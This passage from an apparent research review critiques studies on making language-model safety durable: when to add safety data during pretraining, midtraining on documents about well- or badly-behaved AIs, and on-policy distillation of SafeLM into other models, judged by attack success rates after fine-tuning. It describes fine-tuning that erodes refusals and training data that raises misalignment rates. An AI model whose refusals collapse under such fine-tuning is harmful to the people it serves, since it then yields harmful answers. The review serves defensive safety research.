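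### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is the only one of these studies whose main question is timing. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced SafeLM's safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced the safety data, they trained each model only on documents with the safest score. They used all of SafeLM's methods for one set of models and all except the harmfulness tags for another.

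They then gave every model the same post-training and fine-tuned it on GSM8K for one epoch, with a peak learning rate of 0.00002, twice the rate in the GSM8K test by Shang and colleagues. Maini and colleagues probably used the same settings in the original SafeLM experiment, since the two teams overlap. If so, the higher rate may help explain why SafeLM did worse in that experiment.

The best time to introduce safety data depended on the decoding method. After GSM8K fine-tuning, the safest model with SafeBeam was the one that had seen safety data and tags from the beginning, while with ordinary decoding it was the one that started at 20%. Before that fine-tuning, the safest models with ordinary decoding were those that started at 20% or 60%. The paper summarises these results as a benefit from introducing safety data "earlier", which is true mainly in comparison with starting very late or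 never.

According to the abstract, the researchers kept the underlying data fixed and varied only the timing, but they acknowledge in an appendix that they did not control the amount of safety data. Once introduced, the safety data continued until the end of pretraining, so models that got it earlier also saw more of it. If the rewritten pages were always about a sixth of the mixture, the models saw roughly 100, 80, 40 and 0 billion tokens of them.

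The result at 20% is informative despite this flaw, because the model that started at 0% should be the safest whether earlier data or more data is better. With ordinary decoding, it came second to the model that started at 20% and saw about a fifth less safety data. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts first. Another possibility is that the benefits level off, so that 80 billion tokens do as much as 100 billion and the remaining difference is chance. Each starting point appears to have just one pretrained model, so a small difference between 0% and 20% means little.

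The advantage of starting at the beginning is more plausible for SafeBeam, because SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the harmfulness tag. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of each model's last layer, it separated safe from unsafe text best when tags had been present from the start. But a model that distinguishes harmful text well doesn't necessarily keep refusing. The Llama models that Guo and colleagues studied still seemed to recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning had disrupted their refusals.

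Every model that received safety data was still training on it when pretraining ended, so the experiment can't show whether early data has a lasting effect of its own or whether each model benefited from what it had seen recently. To find out, the researchers could give three models 40 billion tokens of rewritten pages each, one at the beginning of pretraining, one in the middle and one at the end. Based on their reported compute use, that would take about 15,000 GPU-hours.

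### The last tenth of base training

Tice and colleagues provide some evidence that safety data doesn't have to be included from the start of pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and then 50 billion in midtraining. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, still produced most of the reduction in misalignment. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

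The version with these documents throughout had about 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. If the late version used the same midtraining mixture, it got most of the benefit from about a tenth of the documents. That would be evidence against both the amount of data and its early timing as the source of the durability. The documents might only need to resemble ordinary pretraining text, or the most recent training data might influence the model more.

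Another of their models shows that early data doesn't determine later behaviour. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AIs, the base model's misalignment rate rose from 45% to 51% on the questions those documents covered. But after identical post-training, this model chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. They suggest that a model that has learned more about a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

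These rates come from multiple-choice scenarios, so they may not apply to refusals. The midtraining result also measures how a model behaves, so a disposition learned in the last tenth of training could still be easier to remove than one reinforced throughout. Fine-tuning both versions on harmful data would test this directly.

### Copying SafeLM's predictions into an ordinary model

Shang and colleagues went further and added the safety after pretraining, using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions. The teacher was SafeLM before instruction tuning. The students were SmolLM2 and two larger Llama models, all ordinary base models.

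In the usual form of distillation, which Shang and colleagues call off-policy, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher corrects it, as follows:

1. Take a passage of up to 256 tokens from SafeLM's safety data and use it as a prompt.
2. Let the student write two continuations of up to 256 tokens each.
3. At every position in each continuation, compute the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
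4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

On-policy training lets the teacher, SafeLM, correct mistakes that it rarely makes itself. A model that learns only from SafeLM's writing may never see what SafeLM would do halfway through a harmful answer, because SafeLM seldom writes that much of one. If the student starts such an answer during on-policy training, it learns how SafeLM would continue it. Qi, Panda and colleagues used a similar method to deepen ordinary refusals, training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

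The loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with reverse KL divergence:

L = Σₗ Σᵥ pₗ(v) log( pₗ(v) / qₗ(v) )

Here pₗ(v) is the student's probability for token v at position l, and qₗ(v) is the teacher's. The researchers average the loss over prompts and continuations. To save computation, they include only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. They then rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to 1.

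Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one that continues a harmful answer and one that breaks it off. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that position is 0.7 × log(7) + 0.3 × log(1/3), or about 1.03. If the student's probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss is largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher.

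Because SafeLM's base model can't follow instructions, a student trained only to imitate it would make a poor assistant. The full loss is therefore 0.7 times the distillation loss plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss on the chat and safety data from the baseline's post-training. The ordinary loss contributes to durability as well as general ability. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter Llama student's ASR rose by 13.49 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, rather than 9.87.

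### The teacher made the difference

The SmolLM2 experiment separates several possible causes. All four models in this table started from the same ordinary base model. The last two columns give average ASR before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Teacher | Author of the training text | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary safety post-training) | | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Post-trained SmolLM2 | student | 1.78% | 15.82% |
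| SafeLM | teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SafeLM | student | 0.16% | 5.16% |

When the student was trained on text it had generated, with SafeLM as teacher, its attack success rate rose by 5.00 points, less than half the baseline's 11.58. The student gave about 35 harmful answers, compared with 99 for the baseline and eight for SafeLM. It kept SmolLM2's abilities, averaging 48.20% on four general tests, compared with 27.42% for SafeLM.

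The student that learned from a post-trained teacher did no better than the baseline, so extra training on the student's own writing doesn't produce durability by itself. However, this teacher started from the same base weights as its student, so the two probably made similar predictions on ordinary web text, leaving the student little to learn. A post-trained teacher with a different pretraining history would be a stronger control.

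When Shang and colleagues switched from student-written to teacher-written text, they also switched from reverse to forward KL divergence, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights. Some of the ten-point difference could come from the change in divergence.

To look for a difference inside the answers, they also took unfinished harmful texts, found places where the base SmolLM2 wrote a harmful word, and measured how much each kind of training reduced that word's probability. On-policy distillation reduced it nearly as much as safety pretraining, while ordinary post-training had little effect. This would fit the idea that the student's safety extends beyond its opening words. But the chart exaggerates the similarity because it shows only five words, which the researchers picked because distillation and safety pretraining both suppressed them strongly.

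### Larger students kept less of the benefit

The Llama students were harder to teach because they divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For instance, SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". The researchers used GOLD, which groups tokens that cover the same text and compares the probabilities of each group. For the 3-billion-parameter student, a simpler method that compared tokens by position led to an ASR of 23.58% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, worse than ordinary post-training.

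| Student | Ordinary post-training, before and after | Distilled from SafeLM, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 2.58% → 14.16% | 0.16% → 5.16% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.55% → 18.74% | 1.70% → 11.57% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.47% → 16.66% | 0.44% → 11.86% |

The result for the largest student is weaker than it looks from the averages. Its advantage is 4.8 points, and 4.5 of those come from TDC, the smallest benchmark, where it gave five harmful answers and the baseline gave 14. On JailbreakBench it did slightly worse than the baseline. Over all 990 requests, it gave about 104 harmful answers and the baseline about 130, a difference of less than two standard errors. The 3-billion-parameter student's advantage is more convincing, at about 105 harmful answers compared with 166 for its baseline.

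Size may not be the reason for the decline, because the larger students also came from another model family and needed GOLD. Without a large student that shares SafeLM's vocabulary, it is impossible to tell whether safety is harder to transfer to bigger models or only between models with different vocabularies.

Shang and colleagues also distilled SafeLM into Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that can read images. Fine-tuning on school science questions raised ASR from 0% to 8.82% in the distilled version and from 0% to 33.26% in a version with only the usual safety training. But the distilled version had received that usual training first, so it had more safety training in total.

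### Is pretraining necessary?

The SmolLM2 student is a counterexample to the strongest claim for safety pretraining, that a model must learn safety during its own pretraining for it to last. The student had been trained on about 11 trillion tokens of ordinary text before it began learning from SafeLM, yet its safety survived fine-tuning on GSM8K much better than the baseline's. Maini and colleagues may be right that later training never removes what a model learned before, but the student's safety still showed considerable durability despite that earlier knowledge.

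The student still depended on SafeLM's safety pretraining, which used more than 100 billion tokens of safety data. Distillation passed on some of the resulting safety with much less training. Shang and colleagues show sample answers from the student after 250, 500 and 1,000 steps, and by step 500 it was refusing properly. Even with a thousand full-length continuations per step, 1,000 steps would amount to only 256 million tokens. If the whole run was close to that short, a modest amount of late training can provide durability when it carries the right information. The number of safety tokens a model is trained on would then be a poor predictor of how long its safety will last.

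This student is the imitator that lost its advantage over the baseline in the BeaverTails experiment once 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. SafeLM kept its advantage, perhaps because pretraining gave it something that imitation can't provide, but the student may also have had too little distillation. Elasticity would predict the same outcome from the amounts of training data alone, because a short period of imitation would have little effect compared with trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

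Training the student for longer would help decide between these explanations. If too little distillation was the problem, the student's resistance to harmful data should improve. A more direct test would skip the teacher and continue pretraining an ordinary model on SafeLM's 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, then fine-tune it and SafeLM on the same harmful mixtures. Based on the compute reported for pretraining, the extra tokens would take roughly 800 to 900 GPU-hours for a model of this size.
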